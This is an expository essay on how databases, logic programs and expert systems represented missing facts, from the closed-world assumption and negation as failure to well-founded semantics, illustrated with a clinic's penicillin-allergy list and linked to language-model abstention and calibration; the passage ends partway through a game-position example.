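# How databases and expert systems represented what they did not know, and what language models can take from it

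## What a system can fail to know

Knowledge systems are computer programs that answer questions from facts and rules people have stored in them. Every such system eventually gets a question about a fact it does not hold, and its builders have to decide whether it should then return "no", "unknown", a number or an error message. From the 1970s on, researchers in databases and artificial intelligence made that decision in several incompatible ways. The problem has returned with neural language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, because they often produce a false answer where "I don't know" would have been right.

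A *fact* is a statement that the system takes as true, such as "Ana is allergic to penicillin". A *rule* lets the system derive new facts from old ones. The textbook section *Propositional Definite Clauses* writes a rule as h ← a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₘ, which reads "h if a₁ and … and aₘ", and treats a fact as a rule with nothing after the arrow. A *query* is a question that a user asks the system to answer from its stored facts and rules.

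A *database* stores facts, usually as rows in tables, and retrieves the ones that match a query. Reiter's (1977) *On Closed World Data Bases* uses the word more broadly, for a collection that can also hold rules such as "all flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals". A *logic program* is a set of facts and rules together with a procedure that tries to prove each query from them. McCarthy's (1984) *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* defines an *expert system* as a program meant to embody what an expert in some domain knows and can do. The best-known example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood.

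### Four patients on an allergy list

Suppose a clinic keeps a list of its patients' allergies. Ana's entry names penicillin. Ben has no entry. Cara has an entry, but the field for the substance is empty. Dev reacted badly after taking penicillin and ibuprofen together, and nobody knows which drug caused it, so his entry reads "penicillin or ibuprofen". A doctor wants to know which of them are allergic to penicillin.

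| Patient | Entry on the list | Allergic to penicillin? | Allergic to anything? | Allergic to penicillin or ibuprofen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | penicillin | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | none | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Cara | substance missing | unknown | yes | unknown |
| Dev | penicillin or ibuprofen | unknown | yes | yes |

Ben, Cara and Dev look alike on the penicillin question but differ in the other two columns. The difference matters in practice because a prescription that combines penicillin with ibuprofen is certainly wrong for Dev but only a risk for Cara.

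One way to see what separates the three is to count what each entry rules out. If the clinic tracks only penicillin, ibuprofen and latex, a patient can have any of eight combinations of allergies, counting "none at all" as one. Ana's entry leaves four of the eight open. Ben's blank leaves all eight. Cara's entry removes only "none at all" and leaves seven, and Dev's also removes "latex alone" and leaves six. In every case exactly four of the open combinations include penicillin, but only for Ana are those four all that remain, which is why only Ana gets a "yes". (The counts are not chances. Four out of six would mean a 67% risk for Dev only if someone had grounds to treat the six combinations as equally likely.)

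Moore (1982), in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*, tied such differences to the kinds of statement that logic allows. In logic, one can state that something has a property without naming the thing, as in Cara's case. One can also state that at least one of two statements is true without specifying which, as in Dev's; Reiter called such an answer *indefinite*. Finally, one can distinguish "known to be not true" from "not known to be true", a distinction that Ben's blank obscures.

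Moore's own example uses three blocks in a row. The left one is green, the right one is blue, and nobody has stated the colour of the middle one. Even so, a green block must be next to a block that isn't green. If the middle block is green, it is next to the blue one, and if it isn't, the green block on the left is next to it. The "yes" in Dev's last column uses the same reasoning by cases. In 1982 Moore knew of no AI system that could do this in general unless its design was explicitly based on formal logic, and the medical expert systems of the day could not do it. Some had rules for particular situations, but there the builders had done the reasoning by cases themselves.

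Every "unknown" in the table depends on choosing the open-world assumption, under which a fact is unknown if the system can neither derive nor refute it. For Ben, one could reasonably choose otherwise. A nurse may have asked him about allergies and written nothing down because he had none, or nobody may have asked.

HL7, an organisation that publishes standards for exchanging medical data, once listed separate codes for "no known allergies" and "no information about allergies" in *Absent or Unknown Allergies*. The current version of its *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide* replaces those codes with ones from SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, but keeps the distinction. A summary whose allergy section has no entries must include a reason, typically "unavailable" or "notasked". The guide is less strict about optional fields. The sending system can leave them out without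 giving a reason, so an omission can mean that no data exist, that the sender is not allowed to share them, or that they are not pertinent.

### Four meanings of "not knowing"

The clinic's gaps are all in its records. But a system can hold every relevant record and still fail to know something, so it helps to distinguish four situations.

**No record.** Ben has no row, and Cara has a row with a value missing. What a reader can infer from a blank depends on how people fill in the records. In a house wiring example from the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, users report only the switches that are up, so a switch they don't mention is down. Similarly, if a clinic's nurses ask every patient about penicillin but write down only the positive answers, a patient with no entry answered no. Most outsiders reading the list couldn't tell that it was kept this way.

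**No proof.** Suppose Ana's entry is changed from "penicillin" to "amoxicillin", a drug of the penicillin family. The list now holds no record of a penicillin allergy for her. The system can still prove the allergy in one step if it has the rule "allergic to penicillin if allergic to amoxicillin". Without that rule it cannot, although a doctor reading the list would draw the conclusion at once. So a proof can be missing because the system lacks a rule, not only because it lacks a fact. In *Propositional Definite Clauses*, a query gets the answer "no" whenever it does not follow from the stored knowledge. The example program returns "no" when asked whether a component named l6 is a light, although l6 may well be one, because nothing in its knowledge base bears on l6.

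**Weak or conflicting evidence.** Ana's entry names penicillin, but suppose a later note reports that she took penicillin last spring with no reaction. One statement supports a proof that she is allergic and the other a proof that she is not, so the extra note leaves the doctor less sure than before. The original entry may also rest on a parent's memory of a childhood rash. A plain list can't record the difference between that memory and a skin test. MYCIN could represent such differences. McCarthy noted that it attached measures of uncertainty, which were not probabilities, to its diagnoses.

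A system can lack knowledge because its builders never put it in. MYCIN's variables ranged over bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Researchers came to understand the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and the program displayed "unrecognized response" when a user entered new bacteria. The user could at least see that failure. McCarthy gave a worse example. If a physician entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

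The fourth kind of ignorance is hard to report because a system can mark a gap only where its design has a place for one. In the cholera case, no lookup failed and no field was blank, so nothing in the program showed that anything was missing. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, named one of the assumptions responsible, *domain closure*, which holds that the individuals in the database are all the individuals that exist. If the clinic's software has no code for latex, no patient's record will ever show a missing latex entry. How much this matters depends on the user. Some of the specialists McCarthy asked thought MYCIN fit for sale if somebody kept it up to date, while others thought it nowhere near usable because it did not recognise its own limits. McCarthy suspected that programmers underrate doctors.

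### What changes with language models

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, assigning a probability to each possibility. In practice, the units are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Whatever the model has absorbed about penicillin or anyone's birthday is in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. Unlike a database, the parameters have no row for Ben that someone could look up and find empty.

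In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), contrasts this with a program that anyone could build from a question-and-answer database and a calculator. Because a lookup either succeeds or fails, the program could answer a fixed set of questions, return "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood.

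In a trained model, the closest equivalent to a missing record is a matter of degree. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training, on a large body of text, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A fact can therefore be effectively missing from a model even if it appeared in the training text.

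"I don't know" has no special status in this process either. It is a string of tokens like any other, and it has to beat the alternatives. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured that competition directly. They collected the tokens with which models begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and put the rest of the vocabulary in a second set. Just before the model produces its first token, they took the highest score in each set (the scores are the raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities) and subtracted:

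margin = best score among answering tokens − best score among abstaining tokens

A margin of zero or more means that the model is about to answer. Across ten models and three sets of questions, its sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. On questions that had no answer, or none in the text supplied, the margin still favoured answering 27% of the time on average. Next-token prediction does not guarantee that a model will favour "I don't know" exactly when it lacks the fact.

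### Abstention and calibration

*Abstention* means declining to answer a question, for instance by saying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, to include refusals of harmful requests and partial abstention, where a model disclaims knowledge but still guesses. The narrower sense is the useful one for missing facts. Nguyen and colleagues likewise distinguish whether a model knows enough to answer from whether it should.

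Even in the narrow sense, the same words can describe two situations. *I-CALM* (2026) separates research on questions that are unanswerable or underspecified from research on questions that have a checkable answer the model lacks. Dev's case is close to the first kind, because no one at the clinic can say which drug caused the reaction. Ben's may be the second, since somebody could ask him.

*Calibration* is agreement between a system's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. When a calibrated system states 80% confidence, about 80% of its answers are correct, and when it states 60%, about 60% are. If only 60% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct, the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes language models as systematically overconfident.

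A system can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in deciding which of its answers to trust. For example, it could assign 50% to its answer on each of 100 yes-or-no questions and get 50 right. Measuring calibration also requires grading each answer, and the grading can be wrong. A grader that looks for an exact match treats any answer missing from its answer key as false. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that, in its own tests, such a grader will mark a valid answer wrong if the key lacks that form of it.

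Both concepts affect the decision whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule with a stated threshold *t*: a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with probability *p* of being correct then earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. Suppose a system assigns 95% confidence to answers that are correct 80% of the time. At 95% confidence, answering should gain half a point per question on average, so the system answers, but it actually loses a full point on average. Under the usual grading, where wrong answers lose no points, the same system would score highest by guessing every time.

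### The answers builders gave

The older systems handled missing facts in five ways. Under the closed-world assumption, a system treats any statement it cannot derive from its records as false, so it concludes that Ben is not allergic to penicillin. Negation as failure, the inference rule of logic programming, lets a system conclude "not P" when every attempt to prove P has failed after finitely many steps. Databases can instead store a null, a marker in place of a missing value, such as the substance Cara is allergic to. MYCIN and its successors graded belief with certainty factors, numbers from −1 to 1 that measure how far the evidence supports or undermines a hypothesis. A completeness statement specifies a scope within which a source contains every true fact, so the clinic could declare its penicillin entries complete without claiming the same for food allergies.

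## Treating what is not recorded as false

The simplest way to handle a statement that a system has no record of is to treat it as false. Airline passengers do this when they find no direct flight from Vancouver to New York in a timetable and conclude that there isn't one. In 1977 Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, named this the "closed-world assumption" and studied when a database can safely adopt it. *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases* (Suchenek and Sunderraman, 1990) traces the practice back to Fortran compilers of the late 1950s.

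### Why leave the negatives out

The first argument for the closed-world assumption is that it reduces how much has to be recorded. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients and its software lists 500 drugs, which makes 500,000 pairs of a patient and a drug. If the clinic has recorded 600 allergies, the other 499,400 pairs are negative facts, more than 800 for every allergy. To get a definite "no" for each of them under the open-world assumption, the clinic would have to enter all 499,400. Under the closed-world assumption, it enters only the 600 allergies, and the system infers the rest.

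Reiter made the same point about Air Canada in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978). The airline had no direct flights between most pairs of cities in the world, such as from Vancouver to Moscow or from Moscow to Bombay.

A smaller example in Reiter's 1977 report shows what happens without the assumption. A school has four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. Its table contains four pairs: a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Anyone reading the table would say that c and d do not teach B. Classical logic returns no names, because nothing in the table rules out that c or d teaches B. To get the expected answers to questions like this, somebody would have to record the other eight pairs as false.

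The saving applies to answering questions, but not to checking new entries. In *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter describes five toy blocks on a table. Under the closed-world assumption, a system can answer questions about the scene from five positive facts that record what rests on what, whereas it would otherwise also need fifteen negative facts and rules. But if a user then enters that the lower of two stacked blocks rests on the upper one, the system can detect the mistake only with a negative rule, "if x supports y, then y does not support x". The builders therefore still have to write such rules.

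### The rule and its two companions

Written out, the assumption replaces a database DB with a larger one:

closed(DB) = DB ∪ { not P(c) : DB does not imply P(c) }

Here P is a relation, such as "is allergic to", and c is a list of names, such as (Ben, penicillin). Under the closed-world assumption, an answer is anything that follows from the larger collection. A missing row alone does not make a fact false. If the system can derive Ana's penicillin allergy from an entry for amoxicillin, it does not treat that allergy as false.

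Reiter summed up the idea as "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false". The formal rule has to be narrower, so it negates only positive statements about named things. If DB implied neither that Ben is allergic to penicillin nor that he is *not*, a system that followed Reiter's summary literally could assume the second statement false and conclude that he is allergic.

Two further assumptions usually accompany the rule, and Reiter (1984), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory*, lists all three side by side. The *unique name assumption* is that different names denote different things. Grant and Minker (1989), in *Deductive database theories*, write it as one inequality for every pair of names, which for 500 drugs comes to 124,750 inequalities. (In practice nobody stores these. The software simply treats two different strings as two different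 things.)

This assumption can fail in ordinary situations. The textbook section *Equality* gives the example of two deliveries, one at 8 a.m. and one at 1 p.m., where nobody knows whether the same person made both. The failure is more dangerous in the clinic. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug, but if a patient's entry says "paracetamol" and the doctor asks about acetaminophen, a system with no rule connecting the two names will return "no".

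The other companion is domain closure, the assumption that the named individuals are all there are:

for every x: x = c₁ or x = c₂ or … or x = cₙ

Without the assumption that it has a name for every patient, the system could establish that each of its 1,000 patients has no ibuprofen allergy and still be unable to conclude that no patient has one.

Reiter called the closed-world assumption "by far the most difficult to formalize" of the three assumptions. The other two are ordinary statements about patients and drugs, so a builder can add them to the database like any others. The closed-world assumption refers to what the database does not imply, so it is a rule outside the database that operates on it.

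### One fact at a time

The main technical result of Reiter's 1977 report is that the software can answer queries without first compiling all 499,400 negatives. As long as the enlarged database is consistent, the software can break any query into queries about single relations, answer each from the original records, and combine the results.

To answer the query "Which patients are allergic to penicillin or ibuprofen, but not to latex?", the system retrieves a list of allergic patients for each substance. It merges the penicillin and ibuprofen lists to handle "or", and subtracts the latex list from the list of all patients to handle "not". It treats "but" as a logical "and", keeping only the patients who appear in both results.

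The single-relation queries need no special treatment, because closing the database never adds a positive fact. If DB does not imply that Ben is allergic to penicillin, the closed database contains the statement that he isn't, so it could imply the allergy only if it were inconsistent.

Queries with "some" or "at least one" take more care. The correct procedure for "For which patients is there at least one drug they are not allergic to?" starts from all 500,000 pairs, removes the 600 allergies, and only then deletes the drug column, leaving the patients. Subtracting everyone who has an allergy from the list of patients would wrongly exclude Ana, who can take nearly all of the 500 drugs. For a query like this the software may well have to generate the unrecorded pairs, but nobody has to enter or store them.

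Splitting an "or" query into two queries and merging their answers fails under the open-world assumption. Suppose Dev's record says he is allergic to penicillin or ibuprofen, without specifying which. A doctor who asks which patients are allergic to penicillin or ibuprofen should get Dev's name. But he is on neither the list of patients known to be allergic to penicillin nor the one for ibuprofen, so merging the lists leaves him out.

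### What goes wrong with Dev

Under the closed-world assumption, Dev's record makes the database contradict itself. His entry implies neither that he is allergic to penicillin nor that he is allergic to ibuprofen, so the rule adds both "Dev is not allergic to penicillin" and "Dev is not allergic to ibuprofen". Together these contradict the entry. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so this one record would let the system derive that Ana is allergic to penicillin and also that she isn't. Reiter himself reported the problem, using a database containing only the statement "Pa or Pb".

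If a doctor asked whether Dev was allergic to penicillin, a simple lookup program would find no such allergy recorded and return "no", without crashing or displaying a warning. It would do the same for ibuprofen. At least one of those answers would be false, and the other would be false or unfounded.

Reiter also proved that a large class of databases, those that are consistent and contain only Horn clauses, stays consistent under the closed-world assumption. A *clause* is a series of statements joined by "or", each of them a fact or the negation of a fact. A *Horn clause* has at most one un-negated statement. Ana's entry qualifies, and so does the rule "allergic to penicillin if allergic to amoxicillin", which is logically the same as "allergic to penicillin, or not allergic to amoxicillin". Dev's entry does not qualify because it has two un-negated statements.

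The reason involves possible worlds, the complete ways the facts could be that agree with the records. If the database consists of plain facts and if-then rules with a single conclusion, keeping only the facts that any two possible worlds share also gives a possible world. The stored facts are true in both worlds, so they are kept. If a rule's conditions are kept, they are true in both worlds, so its conclusion is also true in both and is kept.

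Keeping only the facts true in every possible world leaves one smallest world. Grant and Minker credit this theorem to Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski, who also showed that the facts true in the smallest world are exactly those the database implies. Everything the closed-world rule negates is therefore false in that world. The database and the added negations are all true there, so they can't contradict each other.

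The construction fails at the first step for Dev. In one possible world he is allergic only to penicillin, and in another only to ibuprofen. Their overlap is a world in which he is allergic to neither, which his record rules out.

The Horn condition is sufficient to prevent a contradiction, but not necessary. Suppose a test shows that Dev is allergic to penicillin, and the clinic adds this while keeping the old entry. The database is still not Horn, but the closed-world rule now negates only the ibuprofen allergy, so no contradiction arises.

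### Minker's repair

In 1982 Jack Minker, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a more cautious rule, the *generalized closed-world assumption*. It uses *minimal models*, which are possible worlds that would violate the records if any of their true facts were made false and no others were made true. A Horn database has one minimal model, the smallest world described above. Other databases can have several. Under Minker's rule, the system treats a fact as false only if it is false in all of them.

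Dev's record leaves open six combinations of penicillin, ibuprofen and latex allergies. Two are minimal, "penicillin only" and "ibuprofen only", because each of the other four includes one of these and adds at least one more allergy. Penicillin and ibuprofen each appear in a minimal combination, so the system rules out neither and both remain unknown, which removes the contradiction. Latex appears in neither minimal combination, so the system concludes that Dev is not allergic to it. As under the original rule, the only basis for this conclusion is that the record doesn't mention latex.

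Grant and Minker also give an equivalent definition that does not mention models. The system leaves a fact A open if the database implies "A or K" but not K alone, where K is some other positive fact or several joined by "or". If A is the penicillin allergy, K is the ibuprofen allergy. Latex has no such K. The database implies "latex or penicillin or ibuprofen", but it also implies "penicillin or ibuprofen" alone, so that K does not meet the definition.

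Once the penicillin test comes back positive, the only minimal model is "penicillin only", so Minker's rule changes ibuprofen from "unknown" to "no", although nobody has tested Dev for it. A *weak* version of the rule, which Grant and Minker describe, keeps ibuprofen as "unknown" because the old entry still mentions it. The weak version is clearly better for a prescribing doctor, because the positive penicillin test explains Dev's reaction but doesn't show that ibuprofen is safe.

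Minker's rule does not rule out that Dev is allergic to both drugs, because it negates only single facts. Suchenek and Sunderraman discuss a stronger rule that accepts every clause true in all minimal models. "Not both" is true in "penicillin only" and in "ibuprofen only", so the stronger rule accepts it, again without evidence. Minimal models suit a database where an unmentioned fact is very unlikely to be true, but they suit Dev's case less well because one person can easily have two allergies.

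The repair also takes a lot of computation. Ten patients with records like Dev's, each with two minimal possibilities, give the clinic 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal models, and twenty give over a million. A program can avoid listing them all, but Suchenek and Sunderraman still judged Minker's rule to be of essentially the same order of difficulty as the stronger rule, for which they saw little hope in large databases of this kind. Kong, Williams and Chen (1994), in *The indefinite closed world assumption*, found "serious shortcomings" in Minker's rule and in an extension of it, and proposed another replacement.

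### Conclusions that a new fact can overturn

Even where the closed-world assumption causes no contradiction, it changes what it means for a conclusion to follow, because a new entry can invalidate an earlier conclusion. On Monday the list has no entry for Ben, so the system concludes that he is not allergic to penicillin. On Tuesday a nurse adds his penicillin allergy to the list. Monday's conclusion no longer follows, even though nobody deleted or corrected anything.

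This cannot happen in classical logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* explains, a statement that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more, a property known as *monotony*. A conclusion follows classically when it is true in every possible world that agrees with the premises. Extra premises can only remove possible worlds, and a statement true in all of them is still true in those that remain. Under the closed-world assumption, Monday's conclusion depended on the absence of a premise, so it no longer followed when that premise was added on Tuesday.

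Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* treats the closed-world assumption as one of many *default* rules, all of which draw a conclusion from the failure to deduce something. Another such rule assumes that a traveller's home town is Palo Alto unless the system can deduce a different one. If a travel program plans a whole trip on that assumption and then learns that the traveller starts from Los Angeles, it has to redo the first leg and possibly the last. Reiter proposed attaching to every derived fact a record of the defaults it relied on, so that the program can find and delete whatever depended on a default that no longer applies.

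Some of the warnings concern defaults in general more than the closed-world rule. It is easy to write a default that contradicts a stored fact. The conclusions can also depend on the order in which defaults are applied, as Erik Sandewall had pointed out in 1972. Suppose Dev's case is handled with two defaults: "if you cannot prove the penicillin allergy, conclude the ibuprofen allergy", and the same rule with the drugs swapped. A program that starts with the first default concludes that Dev is allergic to ibuprofen, which blocks the second default. If it starts with the second, it concludes that he is allergic to penicillin instead. Reiter considered such behaviour "clearly unacceptable" and wanted any usable set of defaults to give the same conclusions in every order.

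A program may also be unable to apply a default, because it first has to establish that something is unprovable. No general procedure can do this for rich theories such as arithmetic, and a program might search for a proof forever without learning that there is none. The clinic's list avoids this problem because it has finitely many names and no way of generating new ones. A program can derive every fact that follows from it and then stop.

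Despite this, Reiter did not give up on defaults. He argued that people and programs have to act on incomplete knowledge, so default reasoning "may well be the rule, rather than the exception". A 1975 paper by Ivan Kramosil claimed to prove that default rules were either meaningless or superfluous. Reiter rejected it because he thought it relied on an incorrect definition of a theorem, but he had no finished definition of his own and described the question as open.

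### Timetables, payrolls and Ben

The closed-world assumption is sound when the records contain, or imply, every positive fact of the relevant kind. Airline timetables come close, because the airline decides which flights exist and has good reason to publish them. Reiter observed that such schedules "are designed to be used under the closed world assumption". A payroll is an even better case, because the firm pays exactly the people on it, and being absent from the list is why a person receives no salary.

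This fails if the record has even one gap. If the compiler of a timetable does not know whether Air Canada flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago and leaves the route out, the reader will conclude that there is no such flight, because the format has no way to mark a route as unknown.

The choice of what to record also matters, because it determines what a blank is taken to mean. Suchenek and Sunderraman illustrate this with five orders for parts. If a table lists only delayed orders, any order missing from it is treated as punctual, and the reverse holds if it lists only punctual ones. They recommend storing whichever kind is rarer, which keeps the table short. For a clinic, the harm a mistake could do is a better guide than the length of the table. If the clinic recorded the drugs that each patient is known to tolerate, a blank would count against prescribing the drug. That would be safer,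 but it would need many more entries and would wrongly keep many patients from getting penicillin.

Builders can also exempt particular facts from the assumption. Grant and Minker describe *protected* databases, developed by Minker and Donald Perlis, in which a marker on a fact prevents the system from assuming it false. With this marker, Ben's penicillin allergy would stay unknown while the rest of the list remained closed. But somebody has to know that Ben's blank is a gap before marking it. Completeness statements, a later approach, instead specify which parts of the records have no gaps.

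Without any such marking, the system treats Ben as not allergic to any of the 500 drugs on the clinic's list, including penicillin. All 500 answers are correct if a nurse asked him and he had no allergies, but the doctor gets the same answers if nobody asked him.

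## Treating a failed proof as a no

To apply the closed-world assumption, a program must be able to determine that the database does not imply a statement. *Negation as failure* does this by treating a search that finishes without finding a proof as a "no". Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, works this way. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) recounts that the computer scientist Keith Clark published the standard justification for negation as failure in 1978, at the same time as Reiter's account of the closed-world assumption.

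### Running the penicillin rule

Suppose the clinic's software contains this rule, in which "not" stands for a failed proof:

may_receive_penicillin(x) ← patient(x) ∧ not allergic(x, penicillin)

The software also knows that Ana and Ben are patients, that Ana is allergic to penicillin, and that anyone allergic to amoxicillin is allergic to penicillin. To answer a query, it keeps a list of what it still has to prove. For Ben, the procedure in *Complete Knowledge Assumption* runs as follows:

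1. The list starts with "Ben may receive penicillin". Only one rule has this conclusion, so the program replaces the item with the rule's two conditions, "Ben is a patient" and "not: Ben is allergic to penicillin".
2. "Ben is a patient" is a stored fact, so the program crosses it off.
3. The remaining item is negated. The program sets the list aside and starts a separate proof that Ben *is* allergic to penicillin.
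4. No stored fact matches, but the amoxicillin rule does, so the program tries to prove that Ben is allergic to amoxicillin. No fact or rule has that conclusion, and the separate proof fails.
5. Because the separate proof failed, the program crosses off the negated item. The list is now empty, and the program returns "yes".

For Ana, the separate proof in step 3 succeeds immediately from the stored fact. The negated item therefore fails. No other rule could show that she may receive penicillin, so the program returns "no".

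Ben's blank has now produced more than a "no" to a question about allergies. It has produced a "yes" to giving him the drug.

### Reading "if" as "if and only if"

The stored facts do not rule out that Ben is allergic, so classical logic does not support step 5. Clark's *Negation as Failure* (1978) justifies the step by arguing that the program implicitly stands for a stronger set of statements, its *completion*. Someone who writes rules for a relation usually means to cover every way it can hold. The completion makes this explicit by turning "if" into "if and only if".

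Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, describe how to construct it. For the allergy relation, one first rewrites Ana's entry and the amoxicillin rule so that they have the same left-hand side, moving the names into equations:

allergic(x, y) ← x = Ana ∧ y = penicillin

allergic(x, y) ← y = penicillin ∧ allergic(x, amoxicillin)

One then joins the right-hand sides with "or" and replaces the arrow:

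for every x and y: allergic(x, y) ↔ (x = Ana ∧ y = penicillin) ∨ (y = penicillin ∧ allergic(x, amoxicillin))

The order of these steps matters. Turning the amoxicillin rule into an "if and only if" on its own would imply that everyone with a penicillin allergy is also allergic to amoxicillin, including Ana, who has no recorded amoxicillin allergy.

The answer "no" for Ben now follows by ordinary logic. According to the completion, he is allergic to penicillin only if he is Ana or is allergic to amoxicillin. He is allergic to amoxicillin only if amoxicillin is the same thing as penicillin. The completion includes the unique name assumption, so Ben is not Ana, amoxicillin is not penicillin, and Ben has neither allergy.

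Clark showed that, in general, negation as failure yields only negative facts that follow from the completion. Jaffar, Lassez and Lloyd (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for Horn clause programs, whose rules contain no "not". If the completion implies that a statement about named things is false, then some search for a proof of that statement fails after finitely many steps. This result applies to the allergy rules but not to the rule for giving penicillin, which contains a "not".

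The converse guarantees only that a failing search exists. Suppose a rule has two conditions, and the first leads to an endless search while the second matches no fact or rule. A program that starts with the second condition fails at once, but Prolog starts with the first and never finishes.

Clark's result also depends on the completion being true. If Ben has an allergy that nobody wrote down, the "only if" part is false, and a valid derivation from it still gives the wrong answer.

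Even where the justification holds, "not" behaves differently than in classical logic. Classically, the penicillin rule is equivalent to "x is allergic if x is a patient who may not receive penicillin". If the clinic stored that version instead, no fact or rule would establish that anyone may receive penicillin, so every attempt to prove it would fail and the program would conclude that all patients are allergic. Brass (2017) gives the same warning in *Deductive Databases and Logic Programming*, using a library example in which reversing a rule about available books makes every book count as borrowed.

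### When the search never ends

Suppose someone adds the reverse of the amoxicillin rule, so that anyone allergic to penicillin is also allergic to amoxicillin. To prove that Ben is allergic to penicillin, the program now tries to prove that he is allergic to amoxicillin, and to prove that, it tries again to prove that he is allergic to penicillin. It repeats these two steps forever and never returns an answer.

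Here negation as failure and the closed-world assumption give different results. The database does not imply that Ben is allergic to penicillin, so under the closed-world assumption he isn't. But no search has failed, so we can't conclude anything by negation as failure. The completion now implies only that Ben has both allergies or neither.

Apt and Bol explain that Clark settled for the weaker rule because a program cannot always establish that a statement has no proof, but it can recognise that a particular search has ended in failure. The clinic's program could also avoid the loop by working *bottom-up*, from the stored facts to everything that follows from them. Ben's allergies would never appear among them. Brass cites loops of this kind as a reason to look for a stronger account of negation.

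### A misplaced variable

The queries above name a patient. A doctor could also ask which patients may receive penicillin, leaving x for the program to fill in. Suppose the builder wrote the conditions in the other order:

may_receive_penicillin(x) ← not allergic(x, penicillin) ∧ patient(x)

The program now reaches the negated condition before it has a value for x. It starts a separate proof of "x is allergic to penicillin" and succeeds with x = Ana. The negated condition therefore fails, and so does the whole query. The program returns no names, although it would still answer "yes" if the doctor asked about Ben by name. With patient(x) first, it would have tried Ana and rejected her, then tried Ben and returned his name.

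When x is open, the separate proof succeeds if *anybody* is allergic, so "not allergic" means "nobody is allergic". In a two-line example from Apt and Bol, a number is positive if it is not zero, and 0 is zero. Most Prolog systems will conclude from this that nothing is positive, but also confirm that 1 is positive.

The clinic's staff would soon notice a program that withheld penicillin from everyone, but the same mistake is harder to notice when it suppresses a warning. Suppose a pharmacy's program decides whether to raise an alert for a prescription x by testing "not checked(x)" and then "prescribed(x)". A single checked prescription then suppresses the alerts for all the unchecked ones.

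Clark's remedy was to let the program select a negated condition only once all its variables have values. If the only conditions left are negated ones with variables that still lack values, the program *flounders*, meaning it stops with an error. Programmers can prevent this by making sure every variable in a negated condition also occurs in a condition without "not", as x does in patient(x). According to Brass, most Prolog systems don't enforce Clark's restriction, so avoiding the mistake is up to the programmer.

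### A rule that undermines itself

A cautious builder might want a blank to count against giving penicillin, and write:

allergic(x, penicillin) ← patient(x) ∧ not allergic(x, penicillin)

The rule does no harm in Ana's case, because her allergy is a stored fact. For Ben it has the form "p if not p". To prove that he is allergic, the program must first fail to prove that he is allergic, so it starts another proof of the same thing and never finishes. No answer would be stable anyway, because if the proof failed, the rule would then prove the allergy, and if it succeeded, the rule would no longer apply and the proof would be lost.

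In classical logic the rule would do what the builder wanted, since "p if not p" is equivalent to p. But in the completion it becomes "Ben is allergic if and only if he is not". Every statement follows from that contradiction, including that Ana is not allergic. The program still answers questions about Ana correctly, but the completion no longer explains why those answers are correct. Brass points out that such a rule can go unnoticed in a large program, in a part unrelated to the query.

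One response is to ban such rules. A program is *stratified* if we can assign its relations to numbered levels so that each relation is defined using "not" only on relations at lower levels, and using other relations without "not" only if they are at its own level or below. The original penicillin rule passes, with "allergic" on level 0 and "may receive penicillin" on level 1. The cautious builder's rule fails, because "allergic" would have to be on a lower level than itself.

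Gelfond and Lifschitz report in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* that some database systems, such as NAIL!, prohibited all programs that were not stratified. But the ban also excludes useful programs, such as one that defines a game position as winning if a player can move from it to a position that is not winning. Brass counts about fifteen proposals for what "not" should mean in such programs, and thinks only two of them are of interest to non-specialists.

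### Leaving the loop undefined

The *well-founded semantics*, set out by Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf (1991) in *The well-founded semantics for general logic programs*, gives every statement one of three values: true, false or undefined. Brass describes a way to compute them by repeating two operations until nothing changes. The first adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions already hold. The second finds an *unfounded set*, a group of statements with no independent support, and makes them all false. Every rule for a statement in the group either has a condition already known to fail or relies on another member of the group. Any statements still unsettled at the end are undefined.

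This resolves the endless search over Ben's penicillin and amoxicillin allergies. The rules can establish each allergy only from the other, so the two claims form an unfounded set and both are false.

Baumgartner's *The Well-Founded Model* applies the semantics to the game rule, using four positions. A player can move from c to d, from a to b, and from b to a. A player who cannot move loses.

- There is no move from d, so no rule can make it a winning position, and "d is winning" is false.
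- From c a player can move to d, which is not winning, so "c is winning" is true.
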